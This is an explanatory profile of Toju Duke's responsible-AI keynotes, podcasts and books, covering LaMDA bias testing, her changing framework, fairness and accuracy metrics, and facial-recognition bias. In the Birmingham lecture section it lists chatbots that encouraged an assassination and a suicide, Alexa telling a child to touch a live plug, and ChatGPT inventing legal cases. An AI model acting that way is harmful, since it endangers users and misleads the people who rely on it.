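# Toju Duke's keynotes, podcasts and interviews on responsible AI

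## Speaking from inside Google, 2021 to mid-2023

Toju Duke is a London-based speaker, author and adviser on responsible AI, the practice of building and using AI so that it does not harm people. She worked at Google for ten years, until mid-2023, finally as a programme manager for responsible AI. She also founded Diverse AI, a community interest organisation that supports underrepresented groups in the field, and wrote *Building Responsible AI Algorithms* (2023). Since 2021 she has regularly given keynotes, podcasts and interviews, many of them for business audiences, about the harm AI systems can do and how organisations can prevent it.

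### From advertising to responsible AI

Duke came to AI from marketing rather than engineering. In Future Medicine's *Responsible AI an interview with Toju Duke* (2023), she says she earned a degree in sociology and political science in Nigeria, then worked for a year as a secretary at a non-profit before becoming its digital media editor. A master's degree in the UK led her into marketing, and Google hired her as a specialist in its advertising products. According to Champions Speakers' *Toju Duke*, an agency biography, she moved to hotel advertising in 2015 and became travel product lead for Europe, the Middle East and Africa in 2017.

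Duke found machine learning through a Google course for staff without a technical background. She told the host of Audible's *Ethics in AI* that she attended out of curiosity. In 2026, she recalled in AI Made Simple's *Toju Duke on Why Responsible AI Is a Business Strategy* that she was first attracted to a kind of programming in which nobody spells out each step. Then she read about machine learning's effects on people from underrepresented groups. She said that a shop can recall a faulty product, but nobody can undo the damage once a flawed AI system is released.

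Duke volunteered as a manager in the Irish chapter of Women in AI, a non-profit, from 2020 to 2021, and then led its UK chapter for a year. She also led a group of professionals working on AI problems that affect people of colour. She told Silicon Republic that these experiences gave her the confidence to approach Google's responsible AI team while she was still running travel products. She first spent a fifth of her working time with the team, then joined it full time on a six-month assignment.

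Accounts differ on how long she held the job. Duke said two years, both to Future Medicine in 2023 and on the podcast AI Made Simple in 2026. The podcast's host said three when introducing her, and her SpeakerHub profile, *Toju Duke*, also gives three. Her London Speaker Bureau biography, also titled *Toju Duke*, has "the last couple of years". The difference is probably due to her part-time start. Champions Speakers dates the role to 2020, which makes about three years by mid-2023, while counting from her full-time move in 2021 makes two.

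The Record's *Trying to wring the bias out of AI algorithms*, the write-up of an interview for the Click Here podcast, gives a much larger figure. Its introduction wrongly says Duke spent nearly a decade as a manager of Google's responsible AI programme. A decade was her whole time at the company, and she spent most of it working on advertising and travel.

### Language models and the bias in them

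Much of Duke's work at Google concerned large language models, which are AI models trained on large amounts of text to produce and interpret language. She has talked most concretely about LaMDA, a Google model built for conversation. Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues (2022) describe how they made it in *LaMDA*. They first trained the model on a single task, predicting the next fragment of text, using 1.56 trillion words of public dialogue and other web text, more than 90% of it in English. They then paid crowdworkers to label its responses as safe or unsafe, and used a small number of those labels to train a filter that removes unsafe candidate responses before the user sees them.

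A model trained this way learns whatever patterns the text contains, including unwelcome ones. The result is called algorithmic bias, meaning systematic differences in how well or how fairly a system treats different groups of people. Duke defined the term more narrowly, telling Future Medicine that algorithmic bias, "also known as 'data bias'", means the biases already in the data sets. But the categories she went on to list include evaluation bias and deployment bias, which better data would not fix, because they can arise when people test a finished model against the wrong benchmark or use it for the wrong purpose.

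Duke is one of about sixty authors on the LaMDA paper. *GLaM* (Du, Huang and colleagues, 2021), which describes a larger Google language model, lists her among its 27 authors, and her SpeakerHub profile lists the paper on a third model, PaLM. Author lists of that length show that she belonged to the projects, but not what she did on them. She described her role modestly to The Record, saying that she worked with research teams to make sure their programmes included responsible AI practices.

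### Is the nurse "he" or "she"?

One such practice, she said, was running benchmarks before LaMDA's release. The team checked, among other things, whether the model referred to a nurse as "he" or "her", and how often its outputs mentioned women, men and non-binary people.

An example with invented numbers shows how such a count works. Testers have a model continue the sentence "The nurse came in because" a thousand times, and it writes "she" 870 times, "he" 90 times and "they" 40 times. "She" therefore makes up 870 of the 960 continuations that use "she" or "he", or 91%. For "The surgeon came in because", the model writes "she" 330 times, "he" 620 times and "they" 50 times, so the same calculation gives 330 of 950, or 35%.

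Whether 91% is too high depends on the baseline. It is 41 percentage points above an even split. If 85% of the country's nurses are women, it is only six points too high, but with 960 continuations chance would explain no more than about two of those points, so the model would still be exaggerating the pattern it learned. Someone has to choose a baseline before interpreting the count, and Duke did not tell The Record which one the team used. Leaving out "they" is also a choice, and it excludes some of the people she said the check was meant to count.

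Counting pronouns makes sense because LaMDA's safety filter evaluates one response at a time. No single sentence that calls a nurse "she" is offensive, so the bias shows only across many responses. Thoppilan and colleagues acknowledge that their method may pass on harmful patterns even when every response meets the safety objectives, and they give the example of a model that rarely mentions women as CEOs in a conversation about management. But their discussion of bias contains no pronoun counts, so the story of the nurse check rests on Duke's recollection.

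Du and colleagues published GLaM's results on WinoGender, a test in which each sentence mentions an occupation, another person and a pronoun, and the model has to work out which of the two people the pronoun refers to. A model that relies on stereotypes will make mistakes when the nurse is a "he". GLaM got 71.7% right overall, compared with 64.2% for OpenAI's GPT-3. It scored 70.8% on "he" sentences and 72.5% on "she" sentences, and was equally accurate on sentences that followed the stereotype and those that went against it.

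GLaM looks close to even-handed on that evidence, but the same researchers also gave it openings such as "She was very", collected 800 continuations of each, and counted the descriptive words. "Pretty" was the most common for "she" and was not in the top ten for "he". The main trouble with relying on a nurse count is that a model can pass it and plainly fail another gender test, as GLaM did. A team could even out the pronouns without changing how the model describes men and women. The count would also fail to detect bias in a model that ranks CVs unfairly without writing a pronoun, and it would not work in Turkish, which has a single word for "he" and "she". Du and colleagues write that the field has no agreed way of measuring such bias and recommend a range of tests.

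### The Silicon Republic interview

Duke gave her fullest interview of her first year in the job to Silicon Republic, an Irish technology news site. It has no printed date but can safely be dated to 2021, because she said that Tiny Images, an image data set, was withdrawn "last year", and MIT withdrew it in 2020. At the time she worked in Dublin with Google's product teams for Europe, the Middle East and Africa.

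Duke named three obstacles to ethical AI. One was that developers may be unable to explain an algorithm's outputs, depending on how they built it. Her example was mortgage software built on biased data, which treated people from certain postcodes as unable to afford a loan, so they got more rejections and smaller offers. The harm is clear, but this is an odd example of unexplainable output, because a lender that finds a postcode rule in its software can read and delete it. Opacity becomes a problem when a model infers the neighbourhood from other details in the application and the lender can no longer tell the customer what went wrong.

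Her example for the next obstacle, incorrect "ground truth", fits better. Ground truth means the labels used as the right answers for a model. Duke said that people write those labels and bring their prejudices to them. She cited Tiny Images, a dataset built at MIT and New York University that turned out to contain racist and sexist labels. Google's own work was exposed to a milder form of the same problem. Thoppilan and colleagues report that people aged 25 to 34 were overrepresented among the crowdworkers who labelled LaMDA's responses, and that the study did not examine where the labellers disagreed.

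The last obstacle she discussed was trust, and here she spoke for Google. She welcomed the European Commission's plans for a framework on AI, said that Google supported "thoughtful regulation", and pointed to the company's AI principles and its practice of sharing what it learned with outside developers. She gave no case in which the principles had stopped or changed a product. She could have cited LaMDA, because Thoppilan and colleagues derived the model's safety objectives from those principles and the objectives shaped the labels and the filter. This shows that the principles affected engineering work on at least one model, but not that they would hold against a commercial interest, which is what a sceptical reader would want to know.

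She was still hopeful about the technology. She called AI "the oxygen of tech", because it is in phones, speakers, cars and thermostats, and she hoped it would bring earlier and more accurate medical diagnoses. She wanted to act early to keep today's biases from being "baked into the technologies of tomorrow". She also made a commercial argument. Refyne, a marketing coaching business she had founded, would at some stage turn to ethical AI frameworks, which she expected to improve clients' profits and reputation in the long run. She made similar arguments that November in AI-on-Demand Platform's *Toju Duke is committed to driving ethical AI frameworks* (2021), adding that the teams building AI should be as varied as the people it serves.

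### Podcasts and keynotes, 2022 and 2023

The chapter list in WeAreDevelopers' *A walkthrough on Responsible AI Frameworks and Case Studies* gives a good idea of how she structured a talk in these years. The recording is undated, but she treats the image generators DALL-E and Imagen as recent, which suggests 2022. She spends about nine of the 27 minutes on investment in AI, new models and socially useful projects such as Google's Project Euphonia and Microsoft's AI for Earth. About nine more cover harms, including biased recruitment software and wrongful arrests after facial recognition errors. Eight cover remedies, and in the last minute she appeals to everyone in the industry to act without waiting for regulation.

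In that talk she recommended data audits, adversarial testing (deliberately trying to provoke bad outputs), safety classifiers, and keeping a human in the loop (involving people in training or checking the system). All but the audits closely match the LaMDA team's use of hostile test conversations, a trained filter and paid labellers. Duke was describing a large laboratory's methods to a general audience of developers, who would not have had its budget for labellers and testers.

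The podcasts of this period mixed this material with career advice. Metacast's *Toju Duke* (2022), a 56-minute episode from September 2022, covered bias, the plans of Women in AI UK, confidence for women in technology and her nine years at Google. On 27 July 2023, the data podcast Hub & Spoken (2023) released an episode with her about risk management and guardrails. It introduced her as a Google programme manager. Less than two weeks later, Future Medicine published her statement that she had recently left the company.

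ChatGPT had changed the context for Duke's talks by the time she gave her keynote at the 2023 Scottish AI Summit. The summit's *Building Responsibly in an AI-Driven World* outlines the keynote, which opened with familiar examples of advances in drug discovery and diagnosis before turning to safety, privacy, security and equality. Her emphasis on the speed of adoption was new. Her SpeakerHub abstract for the talk noted that ChatGPT had passed 100 million users within two months and called it the fastest-growing app of all time. John Rodigan, an attendee quoted by London Speaker Bureau, remembered a passionate speech about a fourth industrial revolution and the need to hold companies to account. Agencies select the testimonials they publish, but this one does record a theme of the talk.

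She adjusted her emphasis to suit her audience. At BrightonSEO, a search marketing conference, her keynote was called "The New Era: Embracing AI Technologies in Marketing", and one listener took away that "AI is here to stay" and that marketers should master its benefits. The conference's speaker page, *Toju Duke*, lists her as a Google programme manager and the founder of Diverse AI, so she had started the organisation before she left Google.

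### Recognitions

Duke received two recognitions while at Google, both in late 2021. One was an AI-on-Demand Platform profile of 23 November, part of WAIROES, a campaign the platform ran with Women in AI to make women in the field more visible. Duke was then a manager for Women in AI Ireland, so the profile's praise for her "phenomenal contributions" came in part from an organisation she volunteered for.

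The other is more independent. On 2 December, Women in AI Ethics, a separate organisation despite the similar name, announced its "100 Brilliant Women in AI Ethics" for 2022. The six-person selection committee included the organisation's founder and a professor at the University of Helsinki, and its members could not appear on the list. Duke is number 97 because the list is alphabetical by first name. The published criteria for the 2025 edition are that a candidate identifies as a woman, works primarily on AI ethics or responsible AI, and actively promotes both ethical AI and diversity. Members of underrepresented groups have priority.

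Duke's SpeakerHub profile begins "Recognised as one of the top women in AI", and the host of AI Made Simple repeated the phrase in 2026. Neither says who recognised her. The 2022 Women in AI Ethics list is the closest thing to a source, but it is a poor match because the organisation states that it does not rank anyone and that it looks for "hidden figures and unknown voices". London Speaker Bureau mentions no prize or ranking in its biography of her, though it would have good reason to advertise one.

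## The book and its framework on stage, 2023 to 2025

Duke left Google in mid-2023 to make a career of speaking and advising, and her first book came out that August. The agency JLA lists her in its £5,000 to £10,000 fee band for conference speakers. In her talks she presents a responsible AI framework, a list of areas that an organisation should address when it builds or uses AI. She has revised the list since 2023, and the latest version attaches numbers to parts of it.

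### Ten areas

Duke gave Future Medicine the fullest version of the framework ten days before the book's publication. The ten areas in that version closely match the book's chapters and follow the same order. In *Building Responsible AI Algorithms*, Duke (2023) combined privacy and robustness in one chapter, called explainability "transparency" and added a chapter on the framework itself.

The first items on the list concern the organisation. Responsibility means that staff know which part of a system they answer for, and that they review failures without looking for someone to blame. AI principles state in writing which applications the company will work on and which it will avoid. For data, the company checks that its data sets are accurate and suit the purpose, and that it has the legal right to use them. Duke called both responsibility and principles "the first step". Responsibility is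 the better candidate, because principles won't stop a product unless someone has the job of applying them.

To test a model for fairness, a team decides which characteristics to protect, such as sex or race, and then chooses a measure. The choice is hard because when groups have different underlying rates, meeting one fairness criterion can make another impossible, as Atif and Giudici (2026) point out in *A Rank Graduation metric for Algorithmic fairness*. If a lender's two groups of applicants default at different rates, for example, it can't approve both groups equally often and also wrongly reject good borrowers and wrongly approve bad ones at the same rates in each group, unless its decisions are no better than chance. Duke told Future Medicine that teams need to understand the measures, but she didn't explain how to choose between them.

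Safety covers physical and psychological harm. The team runs benchmarks, tries to provoke dangerous outputs, and uses the results to build guardrails. Human in the loop, as she described it here, mostly concerns training. A diverse group of people labels the data, and human feedback on the model's answers guides further training. For explainability, she suggested documenting and registering data sets and models. This would let an auditor see what went into a system, but a customer denied a loan by that system still wouldn't know why.

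To protect privacy, Duke recommended differential privacy, which adds random noise so that nobody can tell with confidence whether a particular person's data contributed to a result. For example, suppose a company asks 1,000 employees an embarrassing question, and each first tosses a coin in private. If it lands heads, they tell the truth. If it lands tails, they toss again and say yes for heads and no for tails. If 300 of the employees would truthfully say yes, about 400 will say it, 150 because it is true and 250 because of the second toss. The company can subtract the 250 and double the remaining 150 to estimate the true total of 300, but it can't be sure that any particular employee's yes is truthful.

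The noise that protects individuals also makes the results less accurate. The typical error in that survey is about three percentage points, but in a department of 50 people it would be about 12. The noise can therefore hide what is happening to small groups, the people Duke most wants companies to check on.

To make models more robust, Duke suggested adversarial training. A developer makes inputs that fool the model, such as a picture of a stop sign with stickers on it, and trains the model on them with the correct answers attached. She described this as protection against attacks that corrupt a model's data, but this kind of training does little against poisoning, in which someone tampers with the training data.

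The last area, AI ethics, covers the energy that large models use and the low pay and trauma of the workers who label toxic content. The human-in-the-loop approach depends on those same workers. An organisation would measure the energy its models use and question its labelling contractor about workers' pay and trauma.

The interviewer also asked for the best use cases of responsible AI in healthcare. Duke replied that she was not aware of any, a candid answer from someone promoting a framework. She added that DeepMind's AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, and a radiology study "did not need to include responsible AI at these stages". This is reasonable for AlphaFold but less so for radiology, where researchers decide at the start whose scans to train on.

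Duke instead recommended that developers allow for the way a patient's readings vary over time, involve doctors and patients in the design, and use data sets that match the world's population. Matching the world's population is the wrong target for most hospitals, which need data that resemble their own patients, with extra records from small groups. In a proportional sample of 10,000 records, a group that makes up 0.5% of the population would supply only 50.

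### What she told businesses

European Business Magazine's interview with Duke, *Championing Responsible AI*, is undated, but it must have taken place in the last months of 2023, because she said that ChatGPT had launched "last year" and that she had recently published her book. She said ethical AI aims to do no harm, and called responsible AI "the implementation and the practical side" of it, which involves checking data, outputs, security and emissions. The checks differ between systems, she said, because image recognition raises different problems from language models or robotics. She advised businesses to learn what generative AI is, then start from a problem they have and look for a tool that fits it.

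She also said that before ChatGPT "we did not have generative AI", which is wrong. Models that produce text, images or other content already existed, and she had worked on one herself, LaMDA. Metacast listed "Generative models" among her specialities in September 2022, two months before ChatGPT came out. She may have meant that the public had no such tools, since she added that there was no application to work with. But Midjourney and Stable Diffusion, two image generators she named in the same answer, had both opened to the public that summer.

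### The Birmingham lecture

The University of Birmingham's *AI can improve lives, but only if it's built responsibly* is the best record of her standard talk. It summarises the guest lecture she gave at the university's business school later in 2023. She began by asking the audience of more than 200 who embraced AI and who was against it, and seemed surprised by how many were against.

Duke then gave a short history, from the calculating machines of the 1600s to the chatbot ELIZA in 1965. She wanted to recognize a woman's contribution and credited Ada Lovelace with the first programmable machine in 1837, though Charles Babbage designed it and Lovelace published her notes on programming it in 1843. Duke also said that AI assistants always have women's names, which is true of Alexa but not of Google Assistant.

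After the benefits, including work on hunger, education and crisis response, she went through ten failures:

- the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams after a facial recognition error
- Amazon's recruitment tool, which was biased against women
- Apple's credit card, which critics called sexist
- Google Photos, which labelled black people as gorillas
- an exam-grading algorithm that disadvantaged poorer and ethnic minority pupils
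- New York lawyers who cited cases that ChatGPT had invented
- a Korean chatbot that insulted minorities
- a Replika chatbot that encouraged a man to assassinate the Queen
- Alexa telling a ten-year-old to touch a live plug with a penny
- a man who died by suicide after a chatbot encouraged him to sacrifice himself for the climate

Duke said people often ask her how to convince their manager to do responsible AI. She answered by pointing to the failures, which led to lawsuits, damaged reputations and deaths. That answer is hard to reconcile with her later argument that companies don't address bias because fixing it isn't profitable. She then presented the framework, this time without responsibility as a separate area, and ended by asking how to make AI "a friend and not a foe".

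The ten failures make a strong case for doing something, but they can't show that Duke's framework would have prevented them. Three have enough original reporting to test whether it would have, and to check her accounts of them.

### Robert Williams

Hill (2020) described in *Wrongfully Accused by an Algorithm* how police handcuffed Williams on his front lawn near Detroit in January 2020, in front of his wife and two young daughters. Hill reported that someone had stolen watches from a Shinola shop in October 2018, and that five months later an examiner ran a still from the shop's video through the state's facial recognition database.

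The ACLU's *Williams v. City of Detroit* gives the remaining details, though the ACLU represented Williams. The software returned his expired driving licence photo as a possible match. Police then put the photo in a line-up and showed it to a security contractor who hadn't been in the shop and had seen the thief only in the same poor footage. A detective left these weaknesses out of the warrant application, and Williams spent thirty hours in a cell.

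Duke was right that the arrest resulted from facial recognition. But a contractor, a detective and a magistrate were all involved between the software's match and the arrest, so the case is weak support for relying on a human in the loop alone. None of the three had independent evidence, and the contractor was only comparing the software's answer with the pictures that had produced it. Under the June 2024 settlement, Detroit police must now have independent evidence linking a suspect to the crime before they arrest anyone on a facial recognition result. The city also agreed to pay Williams $300,000 (White, 2024, *Facial recognition technology incorrectly flagged a man as a shoplifting suspect*). On AI Made Simple in 2026, Duke still talked about wrongful arrests but no longer named Williams.

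### Amazon's recruitment tool

The Amazon story comes from five people who spoke to Reuters. Dastin (2018), in *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women*, reported that a team in Edinburgh built 500 models to score applicants from one to five stars, using ten years of CVs, mostly from men. The system marked down CVs containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and graduates of two women's colleges. It favoured verbs more common on male engineers' CVs, such as "executed" and "captured".

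At Birmingham, Duke said accurately that the tool was biased against women because Amazon had trained it on data mostly from men. Her later accounts are more dramatic. In early 2024 she told The Record that the tool recognised only male colleges and male names, and that women's CVs were "always dropped". By 2026 she was saying that women "never got through". Dastin described lower scores, not automatic rejection. His sources said that recruiters looked at the tool's recommendations but never relied solely on them, and Amazon said that its recruiters never used the tool to evaluate candidates.

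Her version is partly defensible. One of Dastin's sources said the company wanted a tool that would pick the top five out of 100 CVs, and even a small penalty could keep most women off a list that short. Still, the accurate story is more useful to her argument. People would have noticed within a week if the tool had rejected every woman, but its bias was harder to notice because it was spread across thousands of ordinary words.

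Amazon noticed the bias in 2015, about a year after starting the project, so somebody was doing the kind of checking Duke recommends. The repair failed because engineers neutralised the terms they had found but couldn't guarantee that the models wouldn't use others. Bias wasn't the only reason for closing the project. The tool also recommended unqualified people, and its results were close to random. Amazon disbanded the team by early 2017. Duke's date of 2018 is the year the story came out.

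### Google Photos

On 28 June 2015, Jacky Alciné, a young web developer in Brooklyn, was looking through his pictures when he found that Google's new app had sorted them by subject, according to WNYC's *Why Google 'Thought' This Black Woman Was a Gorilla* (2015). It had put photos of him and a friend under "Gorillas". A Google engineer replied to his complaint within about two hours, according to CBS News' *Google apologizes for mis-tagging photos of African Americans*. The engineer asked for permission to examine his account.

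In the Birmingham summary the two friends are "a black couple", the phrase used in the BBC's *Google apologises for Photos app's racist blunder* (2015). In 2026 Duke changed more details, moving the incident to 2016 and saying that a man looking for holiday memories had typed "gorilla" into the search box. The real incident was worse because the app applied the insult without Alciné searching for anything.

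Duke also said that Google removed the label because it couldn't fix the problem. Michigan Public (2021) confirms the apology and the removal. Removing the label prevents the offensive labelling but doesn't make the model better at recognising dark-skinned faces. Testing on a wide range of faces before release, which the data and fairness areas of her framework both call for, would have had a good chance of catching the problem.

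### From ten areas to seven

In a 2024 interview with Humanize AI, Duke spoke of "five pillars", probably the five areas in the subtitle of *Building Responsible AI Algorithms*: transparency, fairness, safety, privacy and robustness. Five are easier to remember than ten, but these five leave out everything about how the organisation runs itself, so a company could work through them all without putting anyone in charge.

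*Responsible AI in Practice* (Duke and Giudici, 2025) rearranged the list again. Paolo Giudici is a professor at the University of Pavia who develops statistical measures of AI risk. The publisher describes the book as centred on a framework called Safe Human-centered AI, or SAFE-HAI. The seven areas that the host of AI Made Simple listed in 2026 match seven consecutive chapters of the book, so they almost certainly come from it. Duke told the same host that the first book is non-technical and the second more hands-on.

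| Ten areas, 2023 | First book's subtitle, 2023 | SAFE-HAI, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Responsibility | – | – |
| AI principles | – | – |
| Data | – | – |
| Fairness | Fairness | Fairness |
| Safety | Safety | – |
| Human in the loop | – | Human in the loop |
| Explainability | Transparency | Explainability |
| Privacy | Privacy | Privacy |
| Robustness | Robustness | Security |
| AI ethics | – | Sustainability |
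| – | – | Accuracy |

Accuracy is a new area, and sustainability, previously one concern within AI ethics, now has its own. Responsibility and AI principles are not among the seven, although the book has a separate chapter on governance. Data and safety no longer have their own headings. The omission of safety is surprising, since four of the ten failures in the Birmingham lecture involved chatbots or voice assistants producing abusive or dangerous replies, and none of the seven headings obviously covers them. Human-centred AI, the book's name for its human-in-the-loop chapter, comes closest.

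The "SAFE" half of the name almost certainly comes from Giudici's earlier research. The OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* lists a SAFE metric covering sustainability, accuracy, fairness and explainability. According to the entry, the metric is needed because there is no standard overall measure of trustworthiness.

### Putting a number on accuracy

One of the measures in the second book is Rank Graduation Accuracy. *RGA* (Giudici and Raffinetti, 2024) describes it as comparing the order of a model's predictions with the order of the actual outcomes. It can be calculated by hand for a small case.

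If a bank loses £0, £10, £20, £30 and £40 on five loans, adding the losses from smallest to largest gives running totals of 0, 10, 30, 60 and 100, which statisticians plot as a Lorenz curve. Adding them from largest to smallest gives 40, 70, 90, 100 and 100. The model is scored by adding the actual losses in its predicted order, lowest first. If it swaps the £10 and £20 loans, the totals are 0, 20, 30, 60 and 100. Subtracting these from the largest-first totals gives gaps that sum to 190. A perfect ordering would give 200, so the model scores 190/200, or 0.95. Swapping the £10 and £40 loans instead would lower the score to 0.55, and a fully reversed order would score zero.

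Because only the order counts, a model that predicted losses of £0, £1, £2, £3 and £4 would score a perfect 1, and the bank would set aside a tenth of the money it needed. *Correlation Metrics for Safe Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a paper from Giudici's department, gives a real example in which a model of salary growth at a bank scored 0.89 on Rank Graduation Accuracy but explained only 40% of the variation in the actual figures.

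The same paper tested robustness by swapping the top and bottom 5% of values in the input data. The rank-based measure gave 0.76 and the value-based one 0.04. A manager could therefore report the same model as fairly robust or very fragile, depending on the measure.

I expect Duke's audiences would most want a number for fairness, but fairness is the weakest of the measurements. The Pavia paper measures it as the difference between the model's accuracy for men and for women. That difference was under 0.05, which the paper treats as limited bias, even though gender was the second most important variable on the rank-based explainability measure. But a model can be equally accurate for men and women and still treat them differently. Amazon's tool would have passed this test if it had predicted the company's past preference for men equally well for both sexes.

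Atif and Giudici acknowledge that fairness was "less formalized" than the other SAFE measures, and propose a test for whether a model's worst errors fall mainly on one group. They applied it to four kinds of model using US mortgage data, and all four failed the test.

Giudici and Vasily Kolesnikov, a colleague at Pavia, have also combined three of the measures into a single compliance score. It averages accuracy, explainability and robustness but leaves out fairness and privacy, as Sokolov, Giudici and Kolesnikov (2026) explain in *Confidence regions for SAFE AI compliance scores*. With a simple average, a model scoring 0.95, 0.85 and 0.30 gets 0.70, the same as one scoring 0.70 on all three. Researchers reported the score without a margin of error until this paper, which also found that treating the measures as independent gives unreliable margins. In simulations, intervals meant to contain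 the true score 95% of the time did so anywhere from 80.2% to 99.8% of the time.

*S.A.F.E. metrics for high quality artificial Intelligence in finance* presents these measures as suitable for any machine learning method, but they need predictions that can be ranked, such as those from a credit model or a CV ranker. Before applying them to a voice assistant's advice to a child about a live plug, a company would have to score the advice for harm, using the safety tests in Duke's 2023 list.

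## The claim that AI bias has barely improved, 2024 to 2026

Since leaving Google, Duke has argued that AI bias has hardly improved despite years of attention. In early 2024, the host of Click Here asked her what had changed since a US government study of bias in facial recognition almost five years earlier. She told The Record that awareness had grown, but that any change was "not more than 5%, and it's not measurable".

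She probably meant "hardly any", because nobody can say that a change they can't measure is at most 5%. She also didn't say what the 5% was a percentage of, which matters. Suppose a system fails to recognise 3% of one group and 1% of another, and a new version cuts those rates to 0.3% and 0.1%. Both rates have fallen by 90%, but the first is still three times the second, so there is no improvement if bias is measured by the ratio between them.

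By 2026 the claim no longer carried its caveat, and it covered AI in general rather than only facial recognition. The host of AI Made Simple quoted Duke as having recently said in public that the bias problem "hasn't improved more than 5%", and the episode's description states the figure as fact. Duke accepted the quotation and explained why progress was so slow.

Her evidence in 2024 was two anecdotes, one about Amazon's recruitment tool and one about an Alexa error during the 2023 Women's World Cup. She said someone asked Alexa who was playing in the final that day and it answered that there was no match. The incident that made the news concerned England's semi-final against Australia, and the user reportedly got an answer after specifying women's football. So Alexa had the information but treated "football" as the men's game, a real bias that Amazon said it had fixed. But a recruitment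 tool and a voice assistant are too different for a comparison to show whether bias rose or fell between the two incidents.

### Facial recognition since 2019

The government study is a much better starting point. *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2019) tested 189 algorithms on 18.27 million photographs for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

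These algorithms turn each face into a list of numbers, score how similar two lists are, and declare a match if the score reaches a threshold. A false match happens when two different people reach the threshold, and a missed match happens when two photos of the same person fall below it. Most operators use one threshold for everybody, so a group whose members tend to score higher with each other has more false matches.

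Grother and colleagues found that false match rates often differed between groups by a factor of 10 to more than 100. In good-quality photographs, these rates were highest for people from West Africa, East Africa and East Asia, and lowest for people from Eastern Europe. Rates of missed matches usually differed by a factor of less than three, and the pattern depended on the photography. White and African American people had the lowest rates with police mugshots, but with lower-quality border-crossing photographs, people born in Africa and the Caribbean generally had higher rates than others.

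Missed matches have since become much rarer overall. In a June 2026 talk, Patrick Grother, the study's lead author, described "broad durable gains" and illustrated them with one developer's algorithms from 2017 to 2026. Grother (2026) says in *Face Recognition* that a recent leading algorithm will find the right person every time if the database holds a reasonably recent photo and the image quality is good, though he lists demographics and twins among the caveats. The overall improvement is almost certainly far more than 5%. But he didn't break the gains down by group, so the gap between groups may or may not have narrowed.

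Duke's pessimism is better supported on false matches. Grother showed results for one algorithm that mistook one young man born in Poland for another about once in 24,000 comparisons. For young men born in Ghana it did so once in 1,550, or 15 times as often. He also reported that database searches wrongly returned a match for 1 in 16 East Asian women but about 1 in 1,300 East European men. Both gaps are within the range reported in 2019. These few examples from a talk show that the problem persists, but they can't establish a trend. The problem is avoidable, though, because some highly accurate search algorithms already had no detectable gap in false matches in 2019.

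Suppose a shop used the algorithm from the first example, at the same threshold, to compare each customer with a watch list of 1,000 people from the customer's own group. A young man born in Poland who wasn't on the list would have about a 4% chance of setting off a false alert, compared with about 48% for one born in Ghana. A sensible shop would set a stricter threshold, which would reduce both figures but might not close the gap.

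Something similar happened at Rite Aid, an American pharmacy chain. Staff confronted customers and searched an 11-year-old girl because of false facial recognition matches, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes*. Regulators noted more false matches in stores serving mainly Black and Asian communities, and banned the company from using the technology in its stores for five years.

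As of March 2026, the Federation of American Scientists counted at least nine documented wrongful arrests in the US linked to facial recognition. Closing the gap in false matches might not have prevented them. Police often set the software to return a fixed number of candidates per search, so it returns lookalikes even when the culprit isn't in the database. Grother and colleagues point out that the outcome then depends on how well people check the candidates.

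Progress is clearer in a related technology, software that estimates age from a photograph. Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains* reported in May 2026 that differences between demographic groups were falling among the newest algorithms submitted to NIST.

### Image generators and language models

Bias in generative AI was also measurable when Duke gave her interview. *A Unified Framework and Dataset for Assessing Societal Bias in Vision-Language Models*, published in February 2024, describes a test of three image generators with prompts that asked for "a human" without specifying sex or race. Among the pictures whose subject had an identifiable gender, 14% of DALL-E 3's and 1% of Stable Diffusion XL's showed women. Another AI model classified the gender, and the researchers found no mistakes in the 100 classifications they checked by hand.

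Anyone could repeat that count on newer generators and report the change. The two products already differed so much in 2024 that a single percentage for "AI bias" would not have described either.

Language models are harder to judge, because developers have trained them to avoid openly prejudiced answers. To get around this, Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025) adapted a word-association test from psychology in *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*. They might give a model two names, Julia and Ben, and a list of words about home and work, and ask it to match a name to each word. A model that keeps matching Julia to the home words shows a stereotype without saying anything offensive. The researchers tested eight models on 21 stereotypes about race, gender, religion and health, and found bias in most of these areas.

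Their results support Duke's view that bias persists, but they come from models that are now old, and a single round of testing can't show whether the associations have weakened since. Measuring a trend would require running the same test on successive versions of a model, and Duke would need that kind of evidence to support her 5% figure.

### Who builds the systems

Asked why the problem remained, Duke first pointed to the makeup of the teams, telling The Record they were "literally 90% white men" who meant no harm but naturally gathered data about people like themselves.

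The figure is too high for the industry as a whole. McKinsey's 2022 survey, quoted in *Diverse AI Inspires at its Scottish Launch Event* (Carter, 2023), found that women made up 27% of teams developing AI and ethnic minorities 25%. An average group of 100 would therefore include between 48 and 73 white men, depending on how many of the minority members were women. Future Medicine's *AI-READI* puts women at 22% of the world's AI talent.

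Duke may have had Google in mind. Fortune (2022) cited a 2019 report in which women made up 10% of the company's AI research staff, so 90% were men. But those men weren't all white, as roughly four in ten of Google's US employees at the time were Asian. The accurate numbers still support her argument. In the McKinsey survey, 29% of respondents said that no minority employees worked on AI at their organisation.

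Some evidence supports the link she draws between developers and data. Grother and colleagues found that several algorithms developed in China reversed the usual pattern and had low false match rates on East Asian faces. This is probably because their developers trained them on more East Asian faces, since NIST's *FRTE Demographics* lists under-representation in training data as a possible cause of false matches. If so, a mostly white team with better data could get the same result. Missed matches often have other causes, such as poor lighting of dark skin or a camera at the wrong height for a very tall person, and fixing those requires better photography.

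The skew in the data itself is well documented. *Uncurated Image-Text Datasets* (2023) audited a large collection of captioned web images and found that men and people with lighter skin were over-represented, more so than in a hand-annotated collection. Duke described a similar check by Diverse AI, whose volunteers downloaded part of an open image data set and found mostly white men, with few women and very few black or Indian people.

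She also cited Tiny Images, the data set MIT withdrew over offensive labels, and said that scholars had used it for about five years before anyone noticed. The figure is closer to 14 years, since its creators assembled it in 2006 and withdrew it in 2020. They had copied tens of thousands of nouns, including slurs, from WordNet, a lexical database, and used software to download pictures for each one. Duke mentioned the case while explaining how expensive good data is, but reading through the list of nouns would have cost very little, so the case better illustrates a failure to check the data.

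### Who would pay to fix it

Her other explanation was money. She told The Record that representing people from the Global South means going there, and that companies see little profit in it. On AI Made Simple, she recalled that Google had turned down a project to collect more representative images because it would have cost over $1 million and had limited use. She described the Amazon and Google Photos failures as niche problems that didn't affect most customers.

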